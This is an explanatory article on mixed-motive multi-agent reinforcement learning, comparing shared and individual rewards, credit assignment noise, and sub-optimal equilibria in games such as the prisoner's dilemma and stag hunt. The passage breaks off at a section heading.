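# Mixed-motive multi-agent learning: individual rewards, shared rewards and sub-optimal equilibria

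## Agents that share one reward and agents that each have their own

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error in the same environment, so each one's behaviour affects what the others experience. Examples include a fleet of warehouse robots and a simulated supply chain of competing firms. Whoever trains the agents has to decide early on what reward each one should learn to maximise. Agents with a shared reward all train on the same number, usually the sum or mean of all the agents' individual rewards, while agents with individual rewards each train only on their own. Ownership sometimes determines the choice, since agents that belong to different companies will normally have different rewards.

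According to the survey *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023), individual rewards are easier to learn from than shared ones, but games with individual rewards contain many sub-optimal equilibria. Checking either claim requires some definitions, starting with the single-agent case.

### From one learner to several

At each time step a reinforcement learning agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. It then receives a number, the reward, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent's rule for choosing an action from what it observes is its policy, and learning means adjusting that policy so that total reward goes up. Later rewards count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so at γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 that lies ten steps away counts for about 0.35 now. Nobody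 shows the agent the right action; it has to try things and see what they pay. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the discounted reward that follows from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. After each step it moves the estimate part of the way towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′. With finitely many states and actions, and under some conditions on the step size, these estimates converge to the true values. That guarantee assumes an environment whose rules stay put.

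The usual model for several agents is the Markov game, which game theorists call a stochastic game. It has these parts:

- a set of N agents and a set of states S;
- a set of actions for each agent, where one choice from every agent makes up a joint action a = (a₁, …, a_N);
- a transition function P(s′ | s, a), the probability that the joint action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward function R_i(s, a) for each agent i;
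- a discount factor γ.

Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that moving from one agent to several changes only two things. The single action becomes a list with one entry per agent, and so does the single reward. He attributes all the difficulty of the subject to these two changes. Agent i's expected discounted reward now depends on all N policies, but agent i controls only one of them. In many environments, each agent also sees only part of the state. A simple case is the matrix game, which has one state and one step and gets its name because the payoffs for two agents fit in a small table.

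### How the reward functions relate

The definition leaves open how R₁, …, R_N relate to one another. The field's three main settings differ only in this relation, and their states, actions and transitions can be the same. In a team setting, all the reward functions are identical. In a zero-sum setting, the rewards add up to zero for every joint action in every state, so one agent's gain is always a loss to the others. In a mixed-motive setting, the agents have separate rewards, and their interests partly agree and partly conflict. Garrido-Merchán notes that moving a simulator into the team setting can take a one-line edit that returns the same number to every agent.

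*Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a collection of test environments for mixed-motive learning, treats the relative weight of cooperation and competition as a continuous parameter, ranging from team play to zero-sum play.

Du and colleagues illustrate the change of setting with football. Within one side, football is a team game because every player wants the same win, and a player can trust a teammate to pass whenever a pass makes a goal more likely. If players are also paid a bonus for their own goals, the teammate may prefer to shoot instead, and the game becomes mixed-motive.

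Suppose a player can shoot and score with probability 0.3, or pass to a teammate who will score with probability 0.5, and a goal is worth 1 to everyone on the team. The player's expected reward is 0.5 for passing and 0.3 for shooting, so a player who maximises expected reward passes. If the scorer also gets a bonus b, the expected reward for shooting rises to 0.3(1 + b) while passing stays at 0.5, so the player shoots once b exceeds two-thirds. With a smaller bonus, the game is already mixed-motive, but the player still passes. Separate rewards can create conflict, but how much it affects behaviour depends on the size of the rewards and the probabilities of scoring.

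The goal bonus still broadly favours the team, since goals win matches. Du and colleagues then add a far larger bonus, offered by the opposing side's manager to the first player to score an own goal. A player who takes this offer gains individually but ruins the result for the whole team. A social dilemma is a game like this one, in which individually profitable choices leave the group worse off than cooperation would. A designer who controls the rewards can turn a mixed-motive game back into a team game by replacing each player's reward with the sum of all players' rewards.

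### Welfare, equilibrium and independent learning

Welfare, the sum of all agents' individual rewards, is the measure of group performance used here. Du and colleagues list alternatives, such as the reward of the worst-off agent, and suggest considering a measure of inequality alongside the sum. The choice of measure can change which outcome ranks higher. For example, rewards of 10 and 0 have a higher sum than rewards of 4 and 4, but the worst-off agent gets 0 instead of 4.

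An equilibrium, or Nash equilibrium, is a set of policies from which no single agent can gain by changing only its own. If even one agent could raise its reward while the other agents' policies stayed fixed, the set is not an equilibrium. Joint changes don't count, so two agents may be at an equilibrium even though both would gain by switching together. The definition also doesn't involve welfare. An equilibrium is sub-optimal if its welfare is lower than that of some other set of policies.

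The simplest way to train several agents is independent learning, in which each agent runs a single-agent algorithm and treats its co-players as part of the environment. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues trained agents this way, each with its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the Q-values described above. Neither agent reasoned about how the other was learning, which they describe as a kind of bounded rationality.

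Garrido-Merchán shows that an agent can soundly treat its co-players as part of the environment if they all keep their policies fixed. The agent then faces an ordinary single-agent problem, and the optimal policy in that problem is its best reply to them. In a real training run, all the agents change at once, so the condition fails and Q-learning loses its convergence guarantee. The result still explains why equilibria matter to someone running such algorithms. At an equilibrium, every agent's policy is already a best reply to the others, so no agent can improve by learning separately. The result does not establish whether learning reaches an equilibrium, or which one it reaches.

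### Two small games

Two matrix games are enough to show most of what can go wrong. In each table the row agent's reward comes first. The prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs that Garrido-Merchán uses, is:

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, because defecting earns an agent more reward whatever its co-player does. Switching from cooperation to defection raises the agent's reward from 3 to 5 if the co-player cooperates, and from 0 to 1 if the co-player defects. This rules out mutual cooperation and both outcomes in which only one agent cooperates. It also rules out randomising between the two actions, since any weight on cooperation lowers the agent's reward. Welfare is 2 at this equilibrium, compared with 6 under mutual cooperation.

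The stag hunt has a different problem. Two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare without help:

| | Co-player hunts stag | Co-player hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both agents hunt stag, an agent that switches to hare drops from 4 to 3, so this is an equilibrium, with a welfare of 8. If both hunt hare, an agent that switches to stag drops from 2 to 0, so this is also an equilibrium, with a welfare of 4. If one hunts stag and the other hunts hare, the stag hunter gains by switching to hare (0 to 2) and the hare hunter gains by switching to stag (3 to 4), so neither mixed cell is an equilibrium.

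There is one more equilibrium, in which both agents randomise. If the co-player hunts stag with probability p, hunting stag yields 4p on average and hunting hare yields 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. These are equal at p = 2/3, so when both agents hunt stag two-thirds of the time, neither can do better by changing its own mix, and each receives about 2.67 on average. Stag is the better choice when p is above 2/3, and hare is better when p is below it. In the stag hunt in Leibo and colleagues, agents receive only 1 each when both hunt hare, which lowers the threshold to 1/2.

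Agents can miss the good outcome in both games, but for different reasons. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, the good outcome is not an equilibrium, though repetition changes the analysis. In the stag hunt it is an equilibrium, but the agents may still end up at the worse equilibrium.

### Greed and fear

Researchers distinguish these cases by inequalities between four payoffs. Mutual cooperation gives each agent R (reward), and mutual defection gives each P (punishment). When one agent defects on a cooperator, the defector gets T (temptation) and the cooperator gets S (sucker). In the stag hunt, cooperating means hunting stag. Leibo and colleagues call a matrix game a social dilemma when it meets the first three conditions below and at least one of the last two.

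| Condition | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| R > P | 3 > 1, holds | 4 > 2, holds |
| R > S | 3 > 0, holds | 4 > 0, holds |
| 2R > T + S | 6 > 5, holds | 8 > 3, holds |
| Greed: T > R | 5 > 3, holds | 3 > 4, fails |
| Fear: P > S | 1 > 0, holds | 2 > 0, holds |

The third condition rules out games in which the agents would do at least as well by taking turns to exploit each other. Greed and fear are names for inequalities here. Greed means that defecting against a cooperator earns an agent more reward than cooperating would, and fear means the same is true against a defector. A third classic game, chicken, has greed without fear. In the version that Leibo and colleagues give, R = 3, T = 4, S = 1 and P = 0, so each agent does worst when both defect. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) states the inequalities separately for each agent, which extends them to games where the two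 agents have different payoffs.

The distinction affects whether being sure of a co-player is enough for cooperation. In the stag hunt, an agent that was sure its co-player would hunt stag would do the same, because it would earn 4 instead of 3. The same assurance doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma, where an agent earns more reward by defecting even when its co-player is certain to cooperate.

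Leibo and colleagues apply the labels "cooperate" and "defect" to whole policies, because real environments have no single action that counts as defecting. In their game Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 each and can fire a beam. An agent hit twice is removed from the game for a while, leaving its rival alone with the apples. After 40 million training steps, agents trained with scarce apples fired often, and those trained with plentiful apples fired less. The researchers treated the peaceful policies as cooperators and the aggressive ones as defectors, played them against each other, and used the resulting rewards as R, P, S and T. A Markov game that satisfies the inequalities under this procedure is a sequential social dilemma. Gathering turned out to be a prisoner's dilemma, as did Wolfpack, a game in which two wolves hunt prey and both earn a reward if they are close together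 at the capture.

Despite the match between the matrices, Leibo and colleagues found a factor that promotes cooperation in Gathering and discourages it in Wolfpack. A two-by-two table can identify the conflict of interest in an environment without determining what learning agents will do there. This limitation also applies to the two matrices above.

### What the survey's claim requires

Du and colleagues base their claim that shared rewards are harder to learn from on the problem of credit assignment in team games. Every agent receives the same reward, which does not distinguish the agent whose action earned it from one that got in the way. They cite no source for the converse, that individual rewards "are easier to learn from". That claim would hold if an agent's own reward tracked its own actions more closely than the shared reward does. This seems likely where each agent picks its own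 apples, but less obvious where an agent's reward can depend mostly on its co-players' choices.

The claim that individual rewards are easier to learn from should also specify what the agent learns. An agent with an individual reward might quickly learn what increases it, which is different from learning what is good for the group. For example, a bribe for scoring an own goal would presumably be very easy to learn from, but the own goal would hurt the team.

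As for the second half of the claim, the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt each have one sub-optimal equilibrium (the stag hunt has two, counting the randomised one). But theorists picked these textbook cases because they contain such equilibria, so they can't show that games with separate rewards have "many". The claim also implies that team games have fewer sub-optimal equilibria. If team games had just as many, separate rewards would not be the cause.

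The existence of a sub-optimal equilibrium does not show that agents will learn it. Elsewhere in the survey, Du and colleagues make the stronger claim that training each agent on its own reward "is unlikely to result in good outcomes". For the single-shot prisoner's dilemma, this follows almost at once, since there is no better equilibrium for learning to reach. For the stag hunt, it holds only if agents that could have settled on the stag tend to settle on the hare.

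## Choosing a reward: how clearly it shows an agent what its own actions did

Du and colleagues attribute the difficulty of shared rewards to credit assignment, which means working out which agent's action, at which moment, caused a reward. A single learner already has to work out the moment, since a reward may arrive long after the action that earned it. Learners that share a reward must also work out which agent earned it. Suppose ten warehouse robots are each rewarded every minute for the number of parcels the whole fleet delivered. After a minute with many deliveries, each robot's learning algorithm makes that robot's latest behaviour more likely, even if the robot spent the minute blocking the aisle.

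With enough repetition, a robot eventually learns not to block the aisle, because the fleet delivers fewer parcels on average when it does. In practice, the number of repetitions this takes matters.

Much of the research on this question concerns policy-gradient methods, which represent a policy as adjustable numbers that determine the probability of each action. The agent samples an action, observes the reward that follows, and shifts the numbers so that well-rewarded actions become more probable. The gradient is the direction of change that raises expected reward fastest. An agent can only estimate it from experience, which includes the random choices of its co-players. A single estimate may be far off even if the estimates are right on average. Variance measures this spread as the average squared distance of the estimates from their mean.

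A shared reward can stop an agent from learning even when the reward has no noise. For example, two footballers might both receive 1 for any goal. Player A already scores from half its attacks, while player B, a beginner, would score from one in ten. Whenever B takes the ball, the expected shared reward falls from 0.5 to 0.1, so B learns to keep away from the ball. It then no longer gets the practice that might have made it as good as A. An agent like B is usually called a lazy agent. The shared reward is accurate, since B's shooting does hurt the team at this stage. If B were rewarded only for its own goals, it would earn an average of 0.1 for shooting and nothing for standing aside, so it would keep practising, though the team would score less for a while.

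### A ten-agent contribution game

A small game shows how much noise can come from sharing rewards. Ten agents each choose whether to contribute to a common pot. An agent that contributes gives up 1 and adds 2 to the pot, which the game then splits equally among all ten. Suppose one agent's nine co-players each contribute at random half the time, as untrained agents might.

If the agent contributes, it gives up 1 and gets back a tenth of 2, so its own reward changes by 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. The sum of all ten rewards changes by 2 − 1 = +1. The number of co-players who contribute varies around 4.5, with a standard deviation of √(9 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 1.5. Each of them adds 0.2 to the agent's own reward and 1 to the sum, so the standard deviation due to co-players is 0.3 in the individual reward and 1.5 in the summed reward. The signal-to-noise ratio is the size of the agent's own effect divided by this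 standard deviation.

| | Individual reward | Summed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of contributing | −0.8 | +1 |
| Spread caused by co-players | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 2.67 | 0.67 |
| Trials of each action needed | about 1 | 18 |

The last row gives the number of times the agent must try each action before the difference between the two average rewards is twice its standard error. This number is 8 divided by the square of the ratio. The ratio is four times as high for the individual reward as for the summed reward, so the agent needs one-sixteenth as many samples to find out whether contributing raises or lowers its reward. After one trial of each action, the difference in individual reward has the right sign 95% of the time. The difference in summed reward has the right sign 59% of the time and the wrong sign 24% of the time, and the two trials tie in the remaining cases.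 Training on the mean instead of the sum doesn't help, because dividing by ten shrinks the effect and the spread equally.

The agent quickly learns from its own reward not to contribute, even though each agent ends up with 1 if all ten contribute and 0 if none do. The individual reward is four times clearer than the summed one, but maximizing it makes the group worse off. The survey's claim that individual rewards are easier to learn from is therefore true in this game, but that should not reassure a designer who cares about welfare.

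Splitting the same pot differently can change the direction of the individual reward. Suppose a contributor keeps 1.5 of the 2 it produces, and its nine co-players split the other 0.5 equally. Contributing still adds 1 to the sum, but now it also raises the agent's own reward by 0.5, against a spread of about 0.083. The individual ratio is 6, nine times the summed one, and both rewards favour contributing, so a designer has little reason to share the reward. Clarity and direction are separate properties of a reward, and the designer has to check both.

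Shared rewards are noisiest, and so hardest to learn from, early in training, when all the agents are still exploring. Once co-players contribute 90% of the time, the spread in the summed reward falls from 1.5 to 0.9 and its signal-to-noise ratio rises to 1.11.

### How the noise grows

With N agents in the original contribution game, the summed reward requires 2(N − 1) trials of each action, which is proportional to the number of co-players. Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, found a similar pattern in a one-step congestion game, where each agent assigns one unit of demand to one of several resources and all agents share the cost of overloading them. The true gradient can be computed exactly in this game, so they could measure the error of the usual estimate directly. The estimate's variance rose from 8.9 with 5 agents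 to 5,700 with 1,500 agents. They describe this growth as almost linear, though it is a little faster, since the variance rose 640-fold for 300 times as many agents.

The variance grows because a summed reward adds up many uncertain quantities. Each agent's gradient estimate contains one term per agent in the group, estimating how its action affects that agent's future reward. Kapoor, Freed and colleagues (2024), in *Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization*, derive an upper bound on the variance of this total and say that it scales roughly linearly with the number of agents. However, if each of M terms has variance v, the bound as written is M²v, which the variance would reach if all the errors were perfectly correlated. Linear growth, to Mv, requires errors that are close to uncorrelated. A designer shouldn't count on linear growth in a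 game where one event, such as a traffic jam, affects every agent's reward at once.

Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, prove a bound that does grow linearly, for a narrower comparison. It concerns critics, which are learned estimates of future reward that an agent uses to judge its actions. An agent can use a critic that values the joint action all n agents actually took, or one that values only its own action, averaged over what its co-players might have done. Using the joint action makes the variance of the gradient estimate higher, by at most

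(n − 1)(εB)² / (1 − γ²).

Here ε is the most that any agent's action can do better or worse than that agent's average, B limits how sharply action probabilities respond to the policy's parameters, and γ is the discount factor. The factor n − 1 appears because the extra variance comes from the random choices of the n − 1 co-players. The bound is an upper limit, so the actual excess may be much smaller. The proof also assumes that both critics are exact, which trained networks are not. Both estimates use the same shared reward, so the theorem does not compare shared rewards with individual ones.

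Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) prove in the appendix to *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* that the difficulty can grow exponentially with the number of agents, rather than linearly. In their example, each of N agents picks 0 or 1, starting with even odds, and every agent receives 1 if all of them pick 1 and nothing otherwise. An agent that estimates the gradient from a single round changes its policy only if the reward arrives, and it then shifts towards 1, which is correct. The probability of this is 0.5^N, so it halves with every added agent, from one round in 1,024 for ten agents to about one in a million for twenty.

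The proposition states a slightly different reward, which is given whenever all agents choose the same action, whether 0 or 1. The proof has to switch to the version above because, if agents are rewarded for either kind of match, an agent whose co-players are all equally likely to choose 0 or 1 gains nothing by favoring either action. The true gradient at the starting point is then zero, so no step counts as correct.

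Lowe and colleagues call the example "somewhat artificial" and use it to illustrate that some simple environments, particularly those with sparse rewards, get much harder as agents are added. Their reward is very sparse, since if nine of ten agents choose correctly, they earn no more than if none did. In the contribution game, by contrast, every extra contributor adds to the sum, and the signal-to-noise ratio falls only with the square root of the number of co-players. The all-or-nothing game also never moves the policies in the wrong direction, because a round without reward wastes time but leaves them unchanged.

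The same example shows why variance alone is a poor measure of difficulty. Lowe and colleagues point out that the variance in their game falls as agents are added, because almost every round yields an estimate of exactly zero. But the average estimate shrinks faster than the noise, and with ten agents the signal-to-noise ratio is only about 0.03.

### Recovering an individual signal from a shared reward

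Sometimes a shared reward is the only one available, or the only one that encourages the intended behaviour. Several methods try to extract a separate signal for each agent from it. Most rely on centralised training with decentralised execution, in which a critic takes all the agents' actions as input during training, and each agent afterwards acts only on its own observations.

In MADDPG, the method Lowe and colleagues propose, each agent has a critic of this kind, so co-players' actions are an input to the critic instead of unexplained noise. In a cooperative communication task, agents trained this way reached the target in 84% of episodes, compared with 32% for DDPG, the single-agent algorithm that MADDPG extends. In a navigation task, MADDPG agents' average distance from the landmarks was only slightly lower than DDPG agents' with three agents (1.77 compared with 1.86) and almost the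 same with six.

This seems to contradict Kuba and colleagues, who argue that a critic of the joint action adds variance. The results differ because Kuba and colleagues assume exact critics. An exact critic of an agent's own action has already averaged over everything its co-players might do. In practice, an agent has to learn that average from noisy samples while its co-players keep changing.

Counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, or COMA, goes further. It asks how the outcome would have differed if this one agent had acted otherwise and everyone else had done the same. The agent's learning signal is

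A_i = Q(s, a) − Σ π_i(a′_i) Q(s, a_−i, a′_i),

where Q(s, a) is the critic's value for the joint action actually taken, a_−i stands for the co-players' actions, and the sum runs over the agent's own alternatives a′_i, weighted by how often its policy π_i picks each. The subtracted sum is called a counterfactual baseline. Subtracting it leaves the gradient unchanged on average, because it does not depend on the action the agent took.

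In the contribution game, if k co-players contribute, the summed reward is k + 1 when the agent contributes and k when it doesn't. An agent that contributes half the time has a baseline of k + 0.5, so its signal is +0.5 for contributing and −0.5 for not contributing, whatever k is. This removes the noise from the co-players' actions while still rewarding the choice that is better for the group. Kuba and colleagues prove more generally that, with COMA's baseline, the upper bound on the excess variance no longer contains the number of agents.

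Yang and Liu state the opposite, that methods of this family still leave noise that grows with the number of agents. The theorem rules this out for COMA with exact critics, but they could well be right about learned critics, because a learned critic gets its values from the same noisy shared reward and any errors go straight into the baseline. COMA also helps little in the all-or-nothing game. An agent's choice there makes a difference only when all nine co-players pick 1, so at the start its counterfactual signal is zero in 511 rounds out of 512.

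Value decomposition starts from Q-learning instead. Value decomposition networks (VDN) write the team's Q-value as a sum of separate Q-values, one per agent. Training fits the sum to the shared reward, and each agent then picks the action that maximizes its own Q-value. This suits the contribution game, where the summed reward is exactly a sum of separate contributions of 1. QMIX allows the team's Q-value to be a more complicated function of the agents' Q-values, as long as it never falls when one agent's Q-value rises.

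Both methods fail when an agent's better action depends on what a co-player does. Suppose two agents each choose between the same two actions, and earn 1 if their choices match and 0 if they differ. QMIX has to rank agent 1's actions without reference to agent 2's choice, and no ranking is right for both of agent 2's choices. If all four combinations are equally common, VDN's best fit gives each a value of 0.5, which doesn't help either agent choose.

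If the environment reports each agent's own reward, a designer who wants a high total can also remove noise by leaving some agents' rewards out of the sum. *Learning Cooperative Multi-Agent Policies with Partial Reward Decoupling* (Freed, Kapoor and colleagues, 2021) trains each agent on the summed reward minus the rewards of agents that its current action cannot affect. Two cars on different roads, for example, can ignore each other's rewards until they approach the same junction. Leaving out those rewards doesn't bias the gradient, since they contributed only noise. The method has to estimate who affects whom, and it does this with a critic that learns how much weight to give each agent's action when predicting another's reward. In a task with 30 agents where each affects one partner, the variance in later training was less than a tenth of what it was with the full sum. The method wouldn't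 help in the contribution game, because every contribution affects every agent's reward.

### Comparisons in training

Lower noise matters only if it leads to better policies. Li and Li (2026), in *Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks*, tested whether it does with simulated drones that must finish tasks scattered over a grid and return to base before their batteries run out. Each task takes up to five time steps, and several drones can work on the same one. Every drone has its own deep Q-network. In the shared mode all drones receive the same reward, while in the individual mode each receives a reward for the progress its own action made and a bonus for remaining battery charge once the mission succeeds.

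On a 5 × 5 grid with two to ten drones, individual and shared rewards led to similar success rates, but drones with individual rewards needed fewer steps. Li and Li then enlarged the grid to 8 × 8 and the fleet from 10 drones to 26, which kept the density of tasks about the same. Drones with individual rewards still completed nearly 100% of missions. With the shared reward, the success rate dropped sharply as the grid grew, and training failed to converge on the larger grids.

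The noise calculation predicts this result, but the comparison favours individual rewards in two ways. Li and Li tuned their training settings on the individual-reward model. More importantly, a drone's individual reward measures how much its action advanced the whole fleet's tasks. This makes it close to a difference reward (the agent's own addition to the group's total) and leaves hardly any conflict between a drone and its fleet. The study is good evidence that clear credit helps when individual rewards already match the group's goal, but it does not show what happens when each drone's owner wants something different.

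In *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments*, Lee, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley (2021) trained agents on a two-player version of the arcade game Space Invaders, once with each player's own score as its reward and once with the sum of both scores. The choice of reward had hardly any effect, and the summed reward did not hurt independent learners. They suggest that identical rewards may have helped the algorithm connect actions of the two players that led to high scores. The lack of harm is hard to reconcile with another passage in the paper, where they blame noisy team rewards for the weaker results of independent learners in this game.

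A simpler explanation is that two agents add little noise to a shared reward. In the contribution game, the summed reward has a ratio of 0.67 with ten agents but 2 with two, so an agent needs two trials of each action instead of 18. The players also had little to coordinate, since they could move past each other and a good policy for one hardly depended on the other. Both players also trained a single network on their pooled experience. Lee and colleagues tested four environments but compared the two rewards only in this one, so their result supports sharing a reward between two agents but gives little evidence about twenty.

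The most informative comparison, from Freed and colleagues, keeps the task the same and changes which agents are penalized for a collision. Eight agents start on the edges of a square and have to cross to the opposite side without colliding. Each agent's own reward grows as it approaches its goal. In one version, the two agents in a collision both receive a penalty. Agents trained on their own rewards learned faster at first than agents trained on the sum of all the rewards, although performance in both groups dropped sharply shortly before training settled. In another version, every agent is penalized except the two that collided, so an agent's own reward no longer penalizes it for its own collisions. Agents trained on their own rewards then learned a poor policy, and those trained on the summed reward did better.

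Freed and colleagues found the same ordering in a social dilemma. Two teams each have a goal region, and an agent earns reward for reaching either one, but entering the other team's region penalizes every member of that team. About half the time, the nearest region belongs to the other team. Agents trained on their own rewards went for the nearest region, and the group did very badly. Agents trained on the summed reward earned a higher total, even though that reward is noisier. Across five runs of each method per task, Freed and colleagues' own method, which drops irrelevant rewards, matched or beat the summed reward throughout. COMA was often unstable, which they attributed to errors in its learned critic.

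### When an agent's own reward does not register its action

In the contribution game, the individual reward was clear but misleading. An individual reward can also carry no information about an agent's own actions. Freed and colleagues tested this with 30 agents in pairs, where each agent earns reward only when its partner moves closer to the partner's goal. An agent's actions don't affect its own reward, so the reward's signal-to-noise ratio is zero and more samples don't help. As expected, agents trained on their own rewards made no real progress, while those trained on the sum of rewards improved.

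Freed and colleagues call that task contrived. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2025) describes a more natural one, where the missing information is harder to spot. Two agents on a small grid each have a door to unlock. An agent gets a small reward as soon as it opens its own door, and both agents also get a larger collective reward if both doors open. The agents share one key, so the first to use it has to drop it for the other. Each agent sees only the nine squares around it, and an agent that finds the key can't tell whether a co-player left it there. Malenfant and Richards call dropping the key a hidden gift.

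Dropping the key doesn't reduce an agent's own reward, so the agents have no conflict of interest over it, and each has a clear individual reward for opening its own door. But an agent receives that reward before it can drop the key, so the reward is the same whether it then drops the key or keeps it. Only the collective reward depends on the drop, and it comes later, if the co-player finds the key, carries it to the right door and opens it. Suppose each door is worth 1, which makes the collective reward 2. If an untrained co-player opens its door this way once in a hundred episodes, dropping the key adds 0.02 to the reward on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.2. The ratio of the two is only 0.1, even with just two agents. It also can't improve by itself, because a co-player can't learn to use a key it doesn't get.

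Malenfant and Richards tested COMA, VDN, QMIX, simple policy-gradient agents and other algorithms on the task, which has two agents and one key. All of them ended up earning the collective reward less often than agents that act at random, which sometimes drop the key by accident. Some agents still learned to open their own doors. COMA, VDN and QMIX, which are designed to recover an individual signal from a shared reward, did worst, and agents trained with them lost even that ability. Malenfant and Richards believe this happened because updating shared value estimates mixed the successful agent's rewards with noise from the unsuccessful one.

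Telling the agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key made no difference. Adding each agent's own last action to its observations helped only the simple policy-gradient agents, which then opened both doors much more often than random agents did. Their networks have a memory, so they could now connect a collective reward with having dropped the key some steps earlier. Results still varied widely between runs. Malenfant and Richards reduced that variation by correcting the gradient to account for how the collective reward depends on the co-player's policy, which changes as the co-player learns.

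## Finding the equilibria and what each one costs the group

A designer's choice of rewards determines which sets of policies are equilibria, so the designer can look for them before training starts. Du and colleagues write that games with individual rewards contain many sub-optimal equilibria, which "gives rise to social dilemmas". This description combines two different problems. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the best outcome is unstable because an agent gains by leaving it, while in the stag hunt it is one of several equilibria. The designer has to change the game to fix the first problem, but agents facing the second may only need a push towards the better equilibrium.

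In a two-agent social dilemma, mutual cooperation has the highest welfare because the definition requires R > P and 2R > T + S. Greed (T > R) makes mutual cooperation unstable, and fear (P > S) makes mutual defection an equilibrium.

Every such game therefore has at least one sub-optimal equilibrium, as *Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also notes. If there is fear, mutual defection is an equilibrium, with a welfare of 2P, which is less than 2R. If there is no fear, the definition requires greed, so one agent defecting on a cooperator is an equilibrium. Switching would lower the defector's payoff from T to R and change the cooperator's from S to P, which is no better. Welfare there is T + S, which is also less than 2R. In chicken, for example, it is 4 + 1 = 5 instead of 6. The definition of a social dilemma doesn't guarantee many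 sub-optimal equilibria.

### Testing an environment with cooperative and defecting policies

Researchers can't write down the payoff table of a video game by inspection, so they estimate it. Leibo and colleagues did this for Gathering and Wolfpack by playing cooperative and defecting policies against each other. They classified policies by a measured behaviour, such as how often an agent fires its beam while both agents are in the game. Policies below one threshold count as cooperators, those above a higher threshold as defectors, and those in between as neither. They played one episode per sampled pair of policies and kept sampling until the average reward for each combination settled.

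They repeated this for many versions of each game. In Gathering they varied how fast apples grew back and how long an agent stayed out after being hit. Most versions that met the definition of a social dilemma were prisoner's dilemmas. The greed came from the chance to remove a rival and take every apple. The fear arose because two aggressive agents tend to knock each other out in turn, which gives each some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one gets none. In Wolfpack they varied the bonus for a joint capture and how close together the wolves had to be, and found all three classic games: prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and chicken. A test of one version is therefore weak evidence about another, even if the two environments differ by a single number.

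The policies can also be obtained without training. *Coopetition-Gym v1*, where each action is a single number, includes 101 scripted policies that each hold a fixed level of cooperation. *CoopEval* (2026) uses language models in place of policies. Its tables show the payoff each player would receive if both could choose which model plays for them, with colours comparing this payoff to the equilibrium and cooperative payoffs of the underlying game.

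The test's main weakness is that it compares only the policies in the table. Mutual defection may look like an equilibrium because the table lacks a policy that dodges the beam, and mutual cooperation may look unstable because it lacks one that retaliates. The repeated prisoner's dilemma below shows how much difference a retaliating policy can make. A designer can look for missing policies by freezing all the agents but one and training that one further. If its reward rises, the original policies were not an equilibrium, but they may not be one even if its reward stays the same, because the algorithm may have failed to find an improvement.

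### Schelling diagrams for larger groups

The table also grows quickly. Ten agents with two policies each have 1,024 combinations, and each combination has ten rewards. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, instead use a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. For each possible number of cooperating co-players, one line shows what an agent receives if it cooperates, and another shows what it receives if it defects. For ten agents, the diagram needs only 20 numbers. The diagram is smaller because it averages over which agents cooperate, so it can mislead if one agent is much better placed to help than another.

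On the diagram, everyone defecting is an equilibrium if the defection line is higher at the left end, where no co-player cooperates. Everyone cooperating is an equilibrium if the cooperation line is higher at the right end, where all co-players cooperate. There can also be equilibria in between. If k agents cooperate, each cooperator has k − 1 cooperating co-players and each defector has k. Nobody wants to switch if the cooperation line is higher at k − 1 and the defection line is higher at k, so these equilibria lie wherever the cooperation line drops below the defection line. A crossing in the other direction is a tipping point, with agents preferring to defect to its left and to cooperate to its right.

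*Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling and Planning* (2024) has diagrams of two grid games that show both patterns. In its stag hunt, an agent does better hunting stag if at least one co-player does too, and hunting hare otherwise. In its snowdrift game, where agents clear snow that blocks everyone, an agent does better clearing if nobody else does, and resting otherwise.

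Hughes and colleagues drew diagrams for two games with five agents. In Cleanup, apples grow in a field only if some agents leave it to clear waste from the water supply. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, but they never grow back if agents strip the area. To train cooperators and defectors, the researchers altered the environment. In Harvest, they stopped cooperators from picking apples where few were left. In Cleanup, they removed defectors' ability to clean and gave cooperators a small group reward to encourage cleaning. Both games turned out to be social dilemmas.

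*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tests large language models on extended versions of both games. The layout and some hidden rules change between episodes, so each configuration has its own Schelling diagram. When different models played together, a single cooperative agent could keep apples growing in Cleanup, which reduced its own reward, but it couldn't stop the others from exhausting the apples in Harvest.

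To formally define greed and fear in large groups, Hughes and colleagues compare the average rewards of defectors and cooperators in groups with the same total number of cooperators. This can mislead, because an agent that switches changes the total, so no agent ever faces that choice. The diagram correctly holds the number of cooperating co-players fixed instead. The next game shows how much the two comparisons can differ.

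### A game with 253 equilibria

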